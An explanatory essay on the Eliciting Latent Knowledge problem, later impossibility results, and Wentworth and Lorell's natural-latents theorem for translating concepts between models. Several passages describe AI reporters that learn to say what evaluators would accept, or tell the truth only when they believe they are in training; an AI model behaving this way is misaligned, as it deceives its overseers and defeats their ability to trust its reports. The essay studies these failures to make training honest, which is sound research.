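Christiano and colleagues test ideas with a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a case in which it would fail. They reject a method after a single plausible failure because they want one that will still work when AI systems are far more capable than people, and because they may not get clear warnings before a weaker method fails.

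Better training data doesn't let the builder win the game. AI assistants could help people understand more kinds of tampering, but the predictor may learn things that people cannot discover with a comparable amount of computation. People could instead adopt whatever Bayes net predicts best. In the worst case, that net contains no variable for "diamond", so they still have an accurate model and no way to find their own concepts in it.

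The builder can also penalise features of the reporter itself. A simulator has to contain the person's whole model, while a translator only needs to specify where each human concept is in the AI's model, so a penalty on complexity seems to favour the translator. But the translator may grow as the AI's model becomes larger and stranger, while the simulator doesn't, so past some size the penalty would wrongly favour the simulator.

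Another idea is to penalise reporters that answer only after the video has been predicted, since the predictor works out where the diamond is before it works out what the camera will show. The breaker's counterexample is a thief who disables the camera first and then steals the diamond only if nobody can find out. At that point it is settled that people will see a diamond, but not whether the thief will take it. A reporter penalised for answering late can use the fact that people will see a diamond and answer "safe".

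ARC's *ELK prize results* describe a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more, because a simulator gives the same answer whether the diamond is real or a perfect fake. But a simulator can earn this reward too, by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories that a person would find consistent with the video.

These counterexamples show that the builder has no argument that ordinary training wouldn't produce a simulator, but they don't show that it would. The report is also narrower than MIRI's earlier work because it sets aside borderline cases, such as whether carbon-14 counts as diamond material. A solution would tell people whether the diamond had been stolen, but they would still have to decide what to value in cases their own concepts don't cover.

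### ELK in 2026

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove part of what ARC had argued by example. They use causal influence diagrams to describe training. These are networks that show what affects what, what an agent can observe and what earns it reward. In their example, an AI answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. The developers want to know whether the sun was shining, but they have no measurement of sunshine, so their feedback cannot depend on it directly.

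They proved that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. The agent may instead learn to give the answers that its evaluators would mark as true. Such training could still produce an honest agent, but the theorem doesn't establish how often it will. The theorem also doesn't rule out methods that examine the computation inside the model. Christiano and colleagues had turned to such methods in 2021 for the same reason, since training scores can't distinguish reporters that behave identically in training.

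One proposed approach is to make the AI reason in words. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a predictor that must express its hidden variables as explicit statements in natural language. It uses the same language for what it observes and what it infers, so people can ask about a fact itself and not only about what a person would say. Training also penalises statements whose probabilities are inconsistent with each other. The paper presents this as a partial answer, for knowledge the model can put into words. In the worst case that concerned ARC, the important knowledge has no short description in human terms.

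ARC is now trying to explain how neural networks produce their outputs. In *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post, its executive director sets out a plan to find such explanations automatically and use them to predict when a model's behaviour will change. For example, a model might tell the truth only when it believes it is in training. The 2021 report had already favoured examining the reasons a reporter's answers are consistent, although it had no precise definition of a "reason".

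The plan assumes that good explanations exist for what neural networks do, which the director thinks is very likely. It also assumes that finding an explanation is not much harder than training the network, which the director gives less than an even chance. The post puts the chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete at about 10%. A 2026 post on Anthropic's alignment blog still lists eliciting latent knowledge among the tasks that are hard to supervise, in contrast to problems with public benchmarks.

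### Wentworth's pointers

In 2020, the researcher John Wentworth described the pointers problem, a close relative of ELK. People value things that appear as hidden, or latent, variables in their own world models, such as other people's happiness. The problem is to say what, if anything, those variables correspond to in the environment or in another agent's model. Christiano and colleagues regard it as essentially the same problem as ontology identification.

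The words "if anything" cover some hard cases. Suppose someone justifies nearly all their values by the wish to make their ancestors happy, and then learns that their ancestors no longer exist in any form. They might drop those values, keep them without the justification, or reinterpret "making ancestors happy" as something more abstract. De Blanc's φ would have to translate every state of the new model into a state with happy or unhappy ancestors, using whichever translation predicted best.

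Wentworth later asked when a translation is certain to exist. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) answers this with a theorem about two agents, Alice and Bob, who each explain the same observations with their own hidden variables.

### When a translation must exist

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to a pair of observable variables, X₁ and X₂. It also assumes that each agent's latent variable explains everything X₁ and X₂ have in common, so an agent that knows the latent learns nothing more about X₂ from X₁. Wentworth and Lorell call this second condition mediation. For instance, if X₁ and X₂ are two long series of tosses of the same biased coin, the coin's bias is a mediator.

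Alice wants a guarantee that her latent, Λᴬ, is a function of Bob's latent, Λᴮ, whichever mediator Bob uses. She has this guarantee exactly when her latent also satisfies redundancy, meaning that one can work it out from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone. A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent.

If Alice's latent can be computed from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone, it is information that X₁ and X₂ share. Bob's latent must contain all such information, so it determines Alice's. Conversely, Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent, because X₁ trivially explains what it has in common with X₂. Alice's guarantee covers that choice only if her latent is a function of X₁. By the same reasoning, it must also be a function of X₂.

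Here an ordinary function f replaces φ, with Λᴬ = f(Λᴮ). If Alice's model is the old one and Bob's is the new one, f maps from new to old, as φ does. Unlike φ, f is deterministic, and showing that it exists requires no search over divergences.

Wentworth and Lorell's examples include temperature, which de Blanc used as his opening example but never tested. In a gas at equilibrium, any sizeable chunk gives almost the same estimate of the temperature, and chunks that are far enough apart are almost independent once the temperature is known. For this reason, they expect temperature to be an approximate natural latent, though they give only an informal argument. De Blanc's agent would need observables that both of its models predict, such as thermometer readings from two parts of the gas.

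### How much error the guarantee allows

Real concepts rarely satisfy the conditions exactly, so the theorem includes an error bound. Uncertainty here means entropy, measured in bits, where a fair coin toss has one bit. If mediation holds exactly and each observable leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, then Bob's latent leaves at most 2ε bits of uncertainty about it.

In an example that Wentworth and Lorell calculate, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias in two series of 1,000 tosses and notes which side came up more often in each. Knowing the results of one series leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the other. Knowing the coin's bias therefore leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

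The room example shows how much the choice of observables matters. Suppose the room is equally likely to be cold or warm, and a light at each end turns red with probability 0.2 when the room is cold and 0.9 when it is warm. One look at one light leaves 0.60 bits of uncertainty about the room. The bound is 1.2 bits, which is useless because there was only one bit of uncertainty to begin with. If the room stays cold or stays warm throughout, and each observable is ten independent looks, the remaining uncertainty is about 0.016 bits and the bound is about 0.03.

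With those observables, an agent that adopts the three-state model has to count warm air with cold walls as almost certainly "warm", so the utility of that state is close to 1, compared with 0.91 under de Blanc's criterion. The cold walls don't lower the utility, because the lights don't indicate their temperature. Designers who wanted a room that stays warm would have to choose other observables, much as they would have to choose another test for Kosoy's instrumental rewards.

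### Two models of one reality

De Blanc expected two models of the same reality to resemble that reality and therefore each other. Wentworth and Lorell deny that this follows, citing the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who argued that two theories can agree on every possible observation and still have completely different internal structures. In practice they see a good deal of convergence, since children learn words from a handful of examples and neural networks seem to contain many concepts that people recognise. They want to know when one can rely on this convergence.

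Their answer replaces an assumption about whole models with a condition on a single concept. Alice can check for redundancy in her own model before she sees Bob's. The coin in the sealed box fails this check, which is not part of de Blanc's criterion.

The theorem is less useful for the crisis itself, because it assumes that both models make exactly the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and an agent usually changes its model because the old one predicted badly. The two corridor models, for instance, disagree about how many steps it takes to cross. The guarantee covers only concepts tied to observations that the old model got right. Wentworth and Lorell make the same point about science, where an old theory's concepts are safe to the extent that the theory predicted correctly. De Blanc's method does give an answer for concepts outside the guarantee.

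An average error bound is also weak protection against an agent that searches for exceptions, which is the danger Taylor saw in errors in φ. If tampering makes the translation a coin toss in one case in a million, the average uncertainty rises by only a millionth of a bit. The theorem shows that a good translation exists for the situations that both models expect, but a powerful agent might create other situations.

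### Citations in 2025 and 2026

Wentworth and Lorell's paper addresses the same question as de Blanc's and uses KL divergence for its error terms, but it is parallel work and does not cite his paper among its five references. Friedl and colleagues take their problem from ARC's report, which cites de Blanc, so their connection to his work is indirect.

A search of arXiv for the title of de Blanc's paper turns up no work from 2025 or 2026 that cites it. The search would miss papers that mention it only in their reference lists, so such citations may well exist.
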